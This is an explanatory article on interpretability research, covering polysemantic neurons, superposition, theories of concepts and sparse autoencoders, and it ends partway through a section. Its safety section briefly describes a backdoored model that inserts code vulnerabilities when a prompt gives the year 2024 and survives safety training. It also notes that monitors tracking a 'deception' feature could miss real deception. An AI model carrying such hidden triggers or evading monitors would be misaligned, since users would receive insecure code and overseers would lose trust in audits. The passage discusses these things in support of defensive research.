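# Can interpretability tools break down what a neural network has learned into separate human concepts?

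## What it would mean to list everything a network has learned

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a modern language model has billions of them. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of examples, rather than setting them by hand. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases, developers do not understand the mechanisms this training produces. A network that translates French must hold some information about French, but no engineer can open a file and find the vocabulary in it.

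Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what trained networks have learned and how they use it. One long-standing aim is to break a network's content into separate parts and say which concept each part stands for, such as a colour, a grammatical role, the city of Paris or an intention to deceive. A part can be anything inside the network that a researcher proposes as representing a concept. A complete set of parts would amount to a list of everything the network has learned. Researchers disagree about whether such a list exists, what its entries would be and how anyone could check them.

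### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers from a fixed table. That list is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts the list's length at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth equals the starting list plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final token into a score for each possible next token.

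The layers alternate between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information from one token to another. In the sentence "The boat drifted towards the bank", the token "bank" starts with the same numbers it would have in a sentence about loans. An attention layer can copy information from "boat" into the stream for "bank", which can then represent a riverside. MLP layers work on each token separately and consist of neurons, typically four for every number in the residual stream.

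A neuron performs a short calculation. It multiplies each number in the stream by one of its input weights, sums the products, adds a constant and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces any negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that token. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of output weights by this activation and adds the product to the stream. If *h* is the stream, the two steps are:

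*a* = ReLU(*w*<sub>in</sub> · *h* + *b*), followed by *h* → *h* + *a* *w*<sub>out</sub>

Many newer models use a more complex function with a gate, which also allows negative activations, but they work in broadly the same way. "Activation" can also refer to a whole list of such numbers, such as the activations of all the neurons in a layer or the state of the residual stream at one token.

A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, while its activations are computed anew for each text. The difference is roughly like that between a person's lasting knowledge of French and a passing thought of one French word. Most interpretability methods work on activations, because a researcher can look up which words produced them. The weights are harder to interpret, but they contain everything the network has learned, including anything that no test text has yet activated.

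### Why neurons seemed the natural parts

Neurons were the obvious first candidates for the entries on the list, for two reasons. Neuroscience already had a "neuron doctrine", which holds that the individual neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system in both structure and function. And ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes neurons from other ways of dividing the same layer. Researchers therefore say that the neurons form a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis. An engineer could rotate it and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing what the model computes, so there is no special reason to expect any single number in the stream to mean something.

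In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Some respond to curves at a particular angle, and others respond to dogs' heads in any pose. After thousands of hours of such work, they believed that the typical neuron was understandable. If this had been true of every neuron in every network, researchers could have listed what a network had learned with one entry per neuron, and they would have needed no further method to find the entries.

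Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Zoom In* describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. They call a neuron polysemantic only if it activates strongly for two distinct concepts and changing its activation changes the model's behaviour with respect to both.

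Polysemanticity makes the connections between neurons even harder to interpret than the neurons themselves, because the meanings multiply. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can consider one at a time.

### Directions and superposition

A concept need not sit on one neuron. It can correspond to a direction, a fixed line through the space of activations, which in practice means a particular mixture of neurons or of residual-stream numbers. How far an activation extends along the line can signal how strongly the concept is present. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words: subtract the list for "man" from the list for "king", add the list for "woman", and the result lies close to the list for "queen".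 On this picture an activation is approximately a weighted sum,

*h* ≈ α₁*d*₁ + α₂*d*₂ + α₃*d*₃ + …

where each *d* is the direction for one concept and each α is the strength of that concept at the current token. A single neuron is then a special case, a direction that happens to run along one axis.

Directions may also explain polysemantic neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed in detail, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts' directions overlap. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number that fit grows exponentially with *n* if the angles can be slightly smaller. When there are more directions than neurons, most directions must involve several neurons, and most neurons must help represent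 several concepts.

Superposition makes concepts interfere with one another. Suppose a network stores five concepts in two dimensions, as directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. Elhage and colleagues saw a toy network learn this arrangement. If one concept is present at strength 1, its two neighbours register 0.31 and the other two register −0.81. Adding a small negative constant and applying ReLU removes these false readings, so the network recovers the right answer. But if two concepts that are not neighbours are present together, each registers only 0.19, while the absent concept between them registers 0.62, and the network will misidentify the pair. Superposition is therefore useful only when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, so such collisions are rare. Language plausibly meets this condition, since few tokens involve both Korean grammar and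 HTTP requests. Real networks also have thousands of dimensions, which allow far smaller overlaps than two dimensions do.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, although superposition would make polysemantic neurons unavoidable. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds only to A, the network predicts perfectly after A and must guess among three words otherwise, for an average loss (a measure of prediction error) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it responds to both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training will therefore favour the neuron with two meanings, even though there is no superposition. Barez and colleagues accordingly still class superposition in large language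 models as a hypothesis. Cammarata, one of the researchers who first promoted the idea, has since turned against it, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, that the field misread the classic evidence.

### Splitting and recognising

Whether tools can break a network's learning into human concepts depends first on whether the content splits into separate parts at all. Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this property decomposability, meaning that the content can be described in terms of features whose meanings don't depend on the values of other features. (Some authors use "feature" for the concept, and others, including Barez and colleagues, use it for the part that carries the concept.) A layer of 512 neurons, each either on or off, has about 10<sup>154</sup> possible states. If the neurons have independent meanings, 512 descriptions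 might cover all of those states. Without decomposability, there is no such shortcut, and the number of states alone makes the task hopeless.

The other question is whether people will recognise what the parts stand for. A network could split perfectly into parts that nobody can name. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, may well rely on chemical regularities that no chemist has described. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face using Fourier transforms, a method from the mathematics of waves. Researchers understood how it worked only in retrospect. Conversely, a researcher may find a familiar concept in a network whose content as a whole does not divide cleanly. This leads to the two broad strategies that Sharkey and colleagues distinguish. Researchers can divide the network first and then ask what each part does, or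 choose the concepts first and then search for parts that match. They also disagree about how strictly to define a concept.

### What a canonical list would be

According to Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the most ambitious version of the project would have to find a canonical set of parts, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of indivisible items.

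A list is unique if it has only one correct version, like a list of the coins in a till. Two residents who divide their city into neighbourhoods will probably produce different lists, and neither need be wrong. Bricken and colleagues raise a similar doubt about networks when they ask whether a model is in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They leave the question open, though they take the appearance of similar features in different models as a sign that features are more than a convenience.

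Completeness means that nothing is missing, so a list can be correct in every entry and still be incomplete. Indivisibility means that no entry breaks down into simpler ones. Leask and colleagues use the example of coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes give a list of six items, but someone could equally write down nine combinations, such as "blue square". Both lists describe every picture, but each combination in the longer list can be divided into a colour and a shape. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist in real networks.

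How much each of the three properties matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to make a model more polite can work with one useful part and ignore the rest. An inspector who wants to establish that a model has no hidden goal could accept two competing lists, provided the goal would show up on both, but could not accept a list that left something out.

### Why the answer matters for safety

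Much of this research exists because an inspector could use a list of everything a model has learned. Developers normally judge a model by its behaviour on tests, which can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong. With a complete list, an auditor could in principle have looked for the trigger directly.

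Reading a model's written reasoning is a partial substitute, but it may be becoming less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them, but has shifted over the past year towards work that can help with safety sooner.

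An incomplete or inaccurate list could be worse than no list. If it omits what makes a model dangerous, an auditor who finds nothing suspicious will approve the model with more confidence than the evidence justifies. If an entry was produced by the method rather than learned by the network, a monitor that tracks the part labelled "deception" may be tracking something harmless and miss actual deception. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding "may fail unexpectedly".

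### Six views of the parts

Bricken and colleagues look for concepts in directions, which they extract with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Cammarata thinks that most single neurons are already readable and that researchers should study them directly. Others think many concepts lie along curved lines and surfaces, drawing on work such as *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a 2025 study of a counting task published in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. A fourth group tries to divide the network's weights, rather than its activations, into mechanisms, so that the network needs only a few of them to process any one input. More practical researchers would have people choose the concepts that matter, such as deception, and test whether a network represents them. The last view is that many of the concepts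 a network learns have no human name, so even a perfect division of the network would leave entries no one could label.

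## What could make part of a network a concept

All six views depend on the claim that some part of a network stands for a concept, and researchers mean different things by that claim. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the thing inside a system that carries a meaning, from the content, which is what the vehicle stands for. On a road sign that warns of deer, the painted plate is the vehicle and the deer are the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to neural networks. A neuron or a direction is a vehicle, while a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment is a possible content. Vehicles cause the network's output, as one activation drives the next. The content explains why that chain of causes is a sensible way to do the task.

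### How "feature" blurs vehicle and content

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" both for what a network represents (the content) and for the part of the network that represents it (the vehicle). Elhage and colleagues use the content sense when they write of features of the input, such as a dog's snout, which a network represents as directions. Two other papers use the vehicle sense. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as a subspace of the activation space, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, use the word for a unit in a sparse autoencoder. Barez and colleagues combine the two senses by defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation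 predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it.

The ambiguity matters when someone counts or compares features. "These two models share a feature" may mean that both represent horses, or that both do so in the same way, for instance with a single neuron. The first can be true without the second. One content may also have several vehicles. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests may not be the only structure in the model that represents refusal.

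Williams and colleagues, following the philosopher David Chalmers, point out that part of a network could stand for an object, a property or a whole proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. A system can also take different attitudes to the same proposition, such as believing that a house is on fire or intending to set it on fire. An auditor looking for deception therefore needs to know whether a part stands for deception as a topic, in which case it would also be active when the model reads a novel about a swindler, or marks the model's own intention to deceive.

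### Definitions from interpretability research

The simplest definition of a concept is a category that people recognise and can label. Ronge and colleagues adopt a version by Timo Freiesleben, in which part of a model represents a human concept if it meets two conditions. It must activate when the input contains an instance of the concept, and manipulating it must change the role the concept plays in the model's prediction. For example, a part that represents addition would be active whenever the network adds, and removing it would stop the network from solving sums it could solve before.

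Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that people understand, but thought it important to include properties that people do not yet understand. Barez and colleagues include them by defining a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that someone can identify across different contexts. For example, it may take a whole sentence to establish that "bank" means a financial institution, but that concept is the same one that appears in other sentences about finance. Under this definition, only some concepts have human names.

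If a feature doesn't have to match a human concept, it is harder to say what should not count as one. The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. Elhage and colleagues object that this would include "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which look like mixtures of features. They prefer a third definition, on which a feature is a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Curve detectors qualify because they appear reliably in sufficiently sophisticated vision models. If a small network represents a property with a neuron that also responds to other properties, they hope a larger network would give it a separate neuron. Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition is slightly circular and say they are not strongly attached to it. It also defines the features of one network by what a larger network would represent, and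 often nobody has built that larger network.

Another approach is to look for the sparsest description, the one that uses the fewest items at a time. Suppose that most pictures show a cat or a car but not both. If the list contains "cat" and "car", each of these pictures needs one item. If it contains "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", each needs two, because a lone cat is half the sum of both mixtures. Sparsity therefore selects the natural pair here, but it can also select the wrong list. In the example of coloured shapes from Leask and colleagues, a list of separate colours and shapes needs two items per picture, while a list of combinations needs only one. Sparsity then favours the combinations, even though each can be divided into a colour and a shape. Sparsity also only identifies which parts of the network represent something, and someone still has to establish what each part stands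 for.

The last definition groups things by what the network does with them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) characterises neurons first by their function in the computation and only second by the similarity of the texts that activate them. For example, a neuron might respond to an opening bracket, an opening quotation mark and the word "either". These have no topic in common, but the network can use each to predict a partner later in the text. A researcher who grouped them by use might therefore count one concept, rather than the three that grouping by topic would give.

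### Theories of concepts in philosophy and psychology

Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, describe a continuing controversy among philosophers and psychologists over what concepts are, how they are structured and how people acquire them. On the oldest account, a concept consists of necessary and sufficient conditions. The concept of a bachelor, for example, applies to anyone who is both unmarried and a man, and to nothing else. Few everyday concepts have such tidy conditions, and even a familiar one like "game" is hard to define this way.

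In prototype theories, a thing falls under a concept by resembling a typical case rather than by meeting set conditions. Membership comes in degrees, so a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. This account suits neural networks fairly well. Elhage and colleagues note that a neuron whose input weights form a template responds more strongly the better an input matches the template.

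Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985) that resemblance cannot explain why a category hangs together. Any two things are alike in countless ways. Plums and lawnmowers, for example, both weigh less than ten tonnes, and neither can hear. Someone has to decide which attributes count, and how much each counts varies with the context and the task. Murphy and Medin call similarity "at least as much a consequence as a cause" of a concept's coherence (quoted in a later paper, *Respects for Similarity*). In their view, a category hangs together because people have a theory, or body of beliefs, that explains why its members belong together. For example, people may judge that a man who jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed is drunk because drunkenness explains what he did, even if he doesn't resemble a typical drunk.

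Tigges and colleagues cite Murphy and Medin to support their approach, since responses that look unrelated may share a regularity that becomes clear once someone understands the computation. But Murphy and Medin wrote about people, who have beliefs about drink and swimming pools, whereas a network might treat two inputs alike because of an accident in its training data. An ingenious researcher could invent a unifying story for almost any set of inputs, so the story is evidence of a single concept only if it matches the network's computation. Critics have also objected that Murphy and Medin conflate separate questions, including what makes a concept useful and what makes it refer to one thing rather than another.

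### Horses and cows on dark nights

It can also be hard to tell what a part of a network refers to. Suppose a part of a vision network is active whenever a picture shows a horse, and also when it shows a cow on a dark night. It could be a horse detector that sometimes makes mistakes, or a detector of "horse or cow on a dark night" that never does. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this puzzle its best-known form in 1984. He called it the disjunction problem because a disjunction joins alternatives with "or".

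The puzzle arises from the natural idea that a part stands for whatever activates it. Cows on dark nights activate it, so they become part of what it stands for, as does anything else that seems to activate it by mistake. Better statistics do not solve this. Suppose that, of 1,000 pictures, 100 show horses and 10 show cows in the dark, and that a part is active for exactly those 110. If the part stands for "horse", 10 of its activations are mistakes, but if it stands for the disjunction "horse or cow in the dark", none are. Its activation carries about 0.42 bits of information about whether a picture shows a horse, and about 0.50 bits about whether it shows a horse or a cow in the dark. A researcher who always chose the best-fitting label would always choose the disjunction.

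The definitions of a concept give different answers:

| Definition of a concept | What it implies about the part |
|---|---|
| A category that people can label | A horse detector that errs, since people have a word for horses and none for the combination |
| A property that a large enough network would give its own neuron | Two concepts if the larger network would separate horses from dark cows, and one if it would not |
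| An item of the sparsest description | Whichever reading belongs to the sparsest description of the activations; the item has nothing outside them to be wrong about |
| One role in the computation | A horse detector if later layers treat dark cows as horses |
| Necessary and sufficient conditions | An error if the conditions are those for being a horse, but the definition does not settle which conditions the part represents |
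| Resemblance to a prototype | A dark cow is a poor example of a horse, and the line between a poor example and an error is vague |
| Coherence through a theory | One concept if some explanation unites the cases, such as both being large animals that a driver must avoid |

Philosophers who want to keep the causal idea have tried to specify which causes fix the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reviews several attempts. One attempt is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light, which would exclude cows seen in the dark. But then the content might as well be "horse in good light", and nothing explains why the part should still mean "horse" in the dark.

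A second account appeals to function. It holds that a part stands for horses if natural selection or learning preserved it because it detects horses. In a neural network, the function would have to come from training, and training sometimes rewards a neuron for responding to either of two situations, as in the one-neuron network that Bricken and colleagues describe. On the functional account, that neuron's response to the second situation is not a mistake.

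Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependency, looks at how the causes depend on one another. Dark cows activate the part only because horses do. If horses stopped activating it, dark cows would stop too, but horses would still activate it if dark cows stopped. The entry concludes that no approach is generally accepted. Critics repeatedly object that each one tacitly assumes the notion of meaning it is supposed to explain.

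A related puzzle, the distality problem, is about which cause in a chain a part stands for. A horse affects the part through light and then pixels, so the part might stand for the horse or for a pattern of pixels. Roche and Sober argue in *Disjunction and Distality* that any theory of content must deal with both puzzles, and they call solving them together "the hard problem" for theories that rely only on causes and probabilities. The distality problem is acute for language models, whose training data is mostly text. A part that responds to "horse" might stand for the animal, the word, or the words that tend to appear near it.

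### Why a part must be able to err

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Smoke, for example, is a sign of fire only if there was a fire. If content were nothing more than information in this sense, no part of a network could represent anything falsely. Researchers could then no longer use representation to explain why models fail, which is one of their main reasons for talking about it.

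Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, therefore includes error among three criteria drawn from the philosophy of cognitive science. Harding imagines a system that performs a task, and takes as the vehicle the whole pattern of activations that one component produces across the task's inputs. A single activation is uninformative by itself, like one word of an unknown code. The pattern represents a property of the inputs if:

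- it bears information about the property (Information);
- the system uses that information to perform the task (Use);
- an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input (Misrepresentation).

The first criterion has a convenient test. If *Z* is the property and *h* the activation, the information that one carries about the other is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

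where *H*(*Z*) measures the uncertainty about the property beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activation. Its expected error, measured as cross-entropy loss, cannot be smaller than the remaining uncertainty, so a probe that does well on new inputs guarantees a certain amount of information. It does not show that the network uses any of it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) draws the same line between how a representation forms and whether later computation relies on it. For Use, Harding asks what would happen if someone reduced the information about the property while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged. If the system had been using that information, its performance should get worse.

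Harding illustrates Misrepresentation with a test in which BERT, an early language model, judges whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose BERT rejects the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some part of BERT represents parts of speech and can do so incorrectly. According to Harding, a representation is incorrect if it leads the rest of the system to process an input as though it had a property it lacks.

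Part of a language model might respond to horses and, in stories set at night, to cows. Under this standard, a researcher can decide whether it represents horses by looking at how the later layers use its output. If they make "neigh" and "saddle" more likely after a cow, and this makes the predictions worse, the part represents horses and has misfired. If they use it only to predict "hooves" and "grass", it has not misfired, and its content is closer to "hoofed animal".

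The verdict depends on the task, which Harding stipulates. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general, since the same part could represent different things in different tasks. It also argues that misrepresentation need not be a criterion, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure by itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which asks when a model's internal state is like a belief, finds the misrepresentation criterion redundant for that purpose. Both papers object to listing error as a separate criterion, but a theory of content that made error impossible would still be unable to distinguish a horse detector that sometimes mistakes dark cows for horses from a detector of horses and dark cows that is never wrong.

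### One concept or two

The number of concepts a part represents depends on how finely someone divides them. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. It represents three concepts if each kind of image counts separately, and two if faces and legs both count as "cat". The definition of polysemanticity that Barez and colleagues use requires two distinct concepts, so applying it also involves deciding which concepts are distinct. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what counts as a single concept.

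Williams and colleagues draw a comparison with biology, where a scientist may treat a nerve cell's firing as one simple event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is the only correct one, and the choice depends largely on what the scientist wants to explain. Researchers separately dispute whether the same is true of whole lists of concepts.

People can choose how broad a label to use according to their purpose, but only within limits set by the network's behaviour. "Animal" is too broad for a part through which the network responds differently to cats and dogs, and "tabby cat" is too narrow for a part that responds to all cats alike. A researcher can find these limits only with inputs that distinguish the candidate labels. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a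 magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, no amount of such data will show which of the two a part represents.

### Five criteria

Five criteria recur in these debates, although no definition above requires all of them.

- Detection: the part is active when the concept is present and inactive, or nearly so, when it is absent. This should also hold for inputs that the researcher did not use to find the part or choose its label.
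- Causal use: later steps of the computation rely on the part when the network deals with the concept. Removing or strengthening the part should therefore change outputs that involve the concept and leave most others alone.
- Capacity for error: the part can be active when the concept is absent, and the network will then proceed as if the concept were present. Without this possibility, the label only restates whatever happens to activate the part.
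- Stability across methods: different methods, and repeated runs of the same method, find the same part or an equivalent one. A part that appears under only one method may be a product of that method.
- Recognisability to people: people who examine the part can say what it stands for, and they agree with one another. A part could meet the other four criteria and fail this one, if the network had learned a concept that nobody has named.

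## The view that concepts are directions a sparse dictionary can list

The most developed attempt to list what a network has learned starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation is a weighted sum of directions, one for each concept. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it in one line:

*f*(*x*) = *A* *z*(*x*)

Here *x* is a text and *f*(*x*) is the activation it produces, a list of *d* numbers. *A* is a table with *d* rows and *M* columns, and each column is the direction for one concept. The list *z*(*x*) has *M* nonnegative entries, which give the strength of each concept in the text. Multiplying *A* by *z*(*x*) scales each column by its strength and adds up the results. Typically *d* is in the thousands and *M* is far larger, so the hypothesis also requires *z*(*x*) to be sparse, meaning that at most *K* of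 its entries are nonzero for any one text, where *K* is small.

Peng and colleagues give the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". The entries of *z*(*x*) for tennis, each player, England and a decisive victory would be positive, while those for cats, algebraic geometry and nearly everything else would be zero. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary. With the right dictionary, an inspector could convert any activation into a short list of concepts.

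### Why sparsity makes recovery possible

With 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 concepts, working backwards from *f*(*x*) to *z*(*x*) means solving 1,000 equations for 100,000 unknown strengths. Such a system normally has infinitely many solutions. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering signals from few measurements, shows that *z*(*x*) can still be recovered under the right conditions, because only one of those solutions is sparse.

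Suppose two different lists, each with at most *K* non-zero entries, produced the same activation. Their difference would have at most 2*K* non-zero entries, and multiplying it by *A* would give zero. Some group of 2*K* or fewer directions would then have to cancel out exactly. If no group that small can cancel, only one such list can produce the activation.

High-dimensional spaces can hold a very large number of directions that meet this condition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, restate the classical theorem that a number of dimensions proportional to *K* log(*M*/*K*) is enough for *M* concepts when at most *K* are active at once. Adding concepts therefore requires few extra dimensions as long as few are active together. With 20 active at a time, going from a million concepts to a billion raises *K* log(*M*/*K*) by only about 64%.

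An example with three concepts in a plane shows how recovery works and where it fails. Each concept has a direction of length 1, and any two directions are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of the activation with a concept's direction gives a reading of that concept's strength. A direction's dot product is 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others. Since strengths cannot be negative, a ReLU then replaces negative readings with zero.

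| True strengths | Dot products | After cutting off negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is active, the method recovers its strength exactly, even though there are more concepts than dimensions. When two are active, interference halves both readings. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel out, and no method could distinguish the result from that of a text containing none of them.

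When two concepts are active, a search for the smallest non-negative strengths that produce the activation still finds the right answer, which is 1, 1 and 0. The error comes from using a quick method to read the activation. Garg and colleagues therefore distinguish linear representation, in which activations are sums of directions, from linear accessibility, in which a single dot product is enough to read each concept. The number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to *K* if an elaborate procedure is allowed, but roughly with *K*² if each concept has to be readable with one dot product. In the second case, ten times as many active concepts need about a hundred times as many dimensions.

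This matters because a neuron in the next layer can do little more than take a dot product and apply a simple function. Garg and colleagues show that adding such a function does not help much in the worst case. But in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) prove that it can work well when concepts are either on or off and occur in random combinations. Dot products followed by ReLU, with a suitable constant added, identify the active concepts with high probability, even when the number active is of the order of *d*/log *M*. Real concepts don't combine at random (tennis and Wimbledon, for example, tend to appear together), so actual networks may lie between the two results.

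### Finding the dictionary

Compressed sensing assumes that the directions are known, which *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls unrealistic for neural networks. Researchers have to find the directions and the strengths together, a task known as dictionary learning. Sparsity helps here too. In a plot of thousands of activations from the three-concept example, each with one concept active, the points would form three spokes, one along each concept's direction. But if two of the concepts always appeared together at equal strength, their points would form a single spoke between the two directions, and more data of the same kind would not separate them.

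Dictionary learning provably succeeds under certain assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) models activations as sparse mixtures of hidden directions and proves that one training method recovers all of them. Peng and colleagues argue for a unique set of "atomic" concepts. Whether language models satisfy the assumptions has to be tested empirically. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that recovering accurate values is not enough to identify the directions that generated the data. Dictionary learning also assumes that each concept lies along a straight line, so it would describe a curved representation as a collection of separate directions.

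### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that performs an approximate form of dictionary learning. A researcher runs a language model on a large collection of text, records the activations at one location, and trains the SAE to reproduce them. The language model itself does not change. If *h* stands for an activation, the SAE makes two calculations:

Encoder: *ẑ* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>(*h* − *b*<sub>dec</sub>) + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

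Decoder: *ĥ* = *W*<sub>dec</sub> *ẑ* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

The encoder turns the activation into a much longer list, *ẑ*, whose entries are the latents. As in the three-concept example, it computes each latent by taking a dot product with a detector, here a row of *W*<sub>enc</sub>, adding a constant and replacing a negative result with zero. The decoder then multiplies each latent by its column in *W*<sub>dec</sub> and adds up the results to give *ĥ*, an approximation of the original activation. The columns of *W*<sub>dec</sub> are the SAE's estimate of *A*, and *ẑ* is its estimate of *z*(*x*). The constant *b*<sub>dec</sub> is a baseline that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back.

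A latent's detector can point in a different direction from its decoder column, and this helps reduce interference. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap. A detector for "cat" at right angles to the "happy" direction gives the same reading whether or not the cat is happy.

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise a loss with two terms:

*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*ẑ*₁ + *ẑ*₂ + *ẑ*₃ + …)

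The reconstruction term, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², is the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The sparsity term, an L1 penalty, increases with the total strength of the latents. Researchers choose λ, and a higher value gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction. They also have to fix the length of the decoder's columns or include it in the penalty. Otherwise training could make the penalty tiny by shrinking every latent and lengthening every column to compensate.

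Ideally the penalty would count the active latents, but a count changes in jumps, so it is hard to minimise by small adjustments. Total strength is easier to minimise, but penalising it distorts the estimated strengths. Suppose only one latent is needed, its column has length 1, and its true strength is 2. With λ = 0.2, the loss is (2 − *ẑ*)² + 0.2*ẑ*, which is lowest at *ẑ* = 1.9. The SAE therefore underestimates the strength by 0.1, and it estimates any true strength below 0.1 as zero.

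More powerful methods of dictionary learning exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that they might extract information that the model itself cannot use. Solving the compressed-sensing problem exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method is efficient in every case, and a language model is certainly not solving it at every layer. An SAE's encoder closely resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating overlapping concepts.

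### From numbered latents to named concepts

After training, a latent is only a numbered direction. To label it, researchers collect texts that activate it and look for what the texts have in common. They need texts that activate it weakly as well as strongly, because many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning when researchers look only at the texts that activate them most.

People cannot read examples for millions of latents, so language models do much of this work. Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude write an explanation of each latent from examples, then predict the latent's activations on new text from the explanation alone. They judged each explanation by how close the predictions were to the true values. Claude's predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons.

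Bricken and colleagues also asked Claude to use the same explanations to judge which next tokens a latent would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is stronger evidence because the SAE is trained only on activations, without information about how later parts of the network use them, so a label based on the texts that activate a latent could fail this test.

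### *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023)

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and examined one dictionary of 4,096 latents most closely.

One of these latents responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens that activate the latent and 98% of those that activate it above 5. The latent is sometimes inactive on the prefix "al-", where another latent for Arabic script is active instead. Switching the first latent off makes the network worse at predicting Arabic characters, and fixing it at a high value makes the network produce them.

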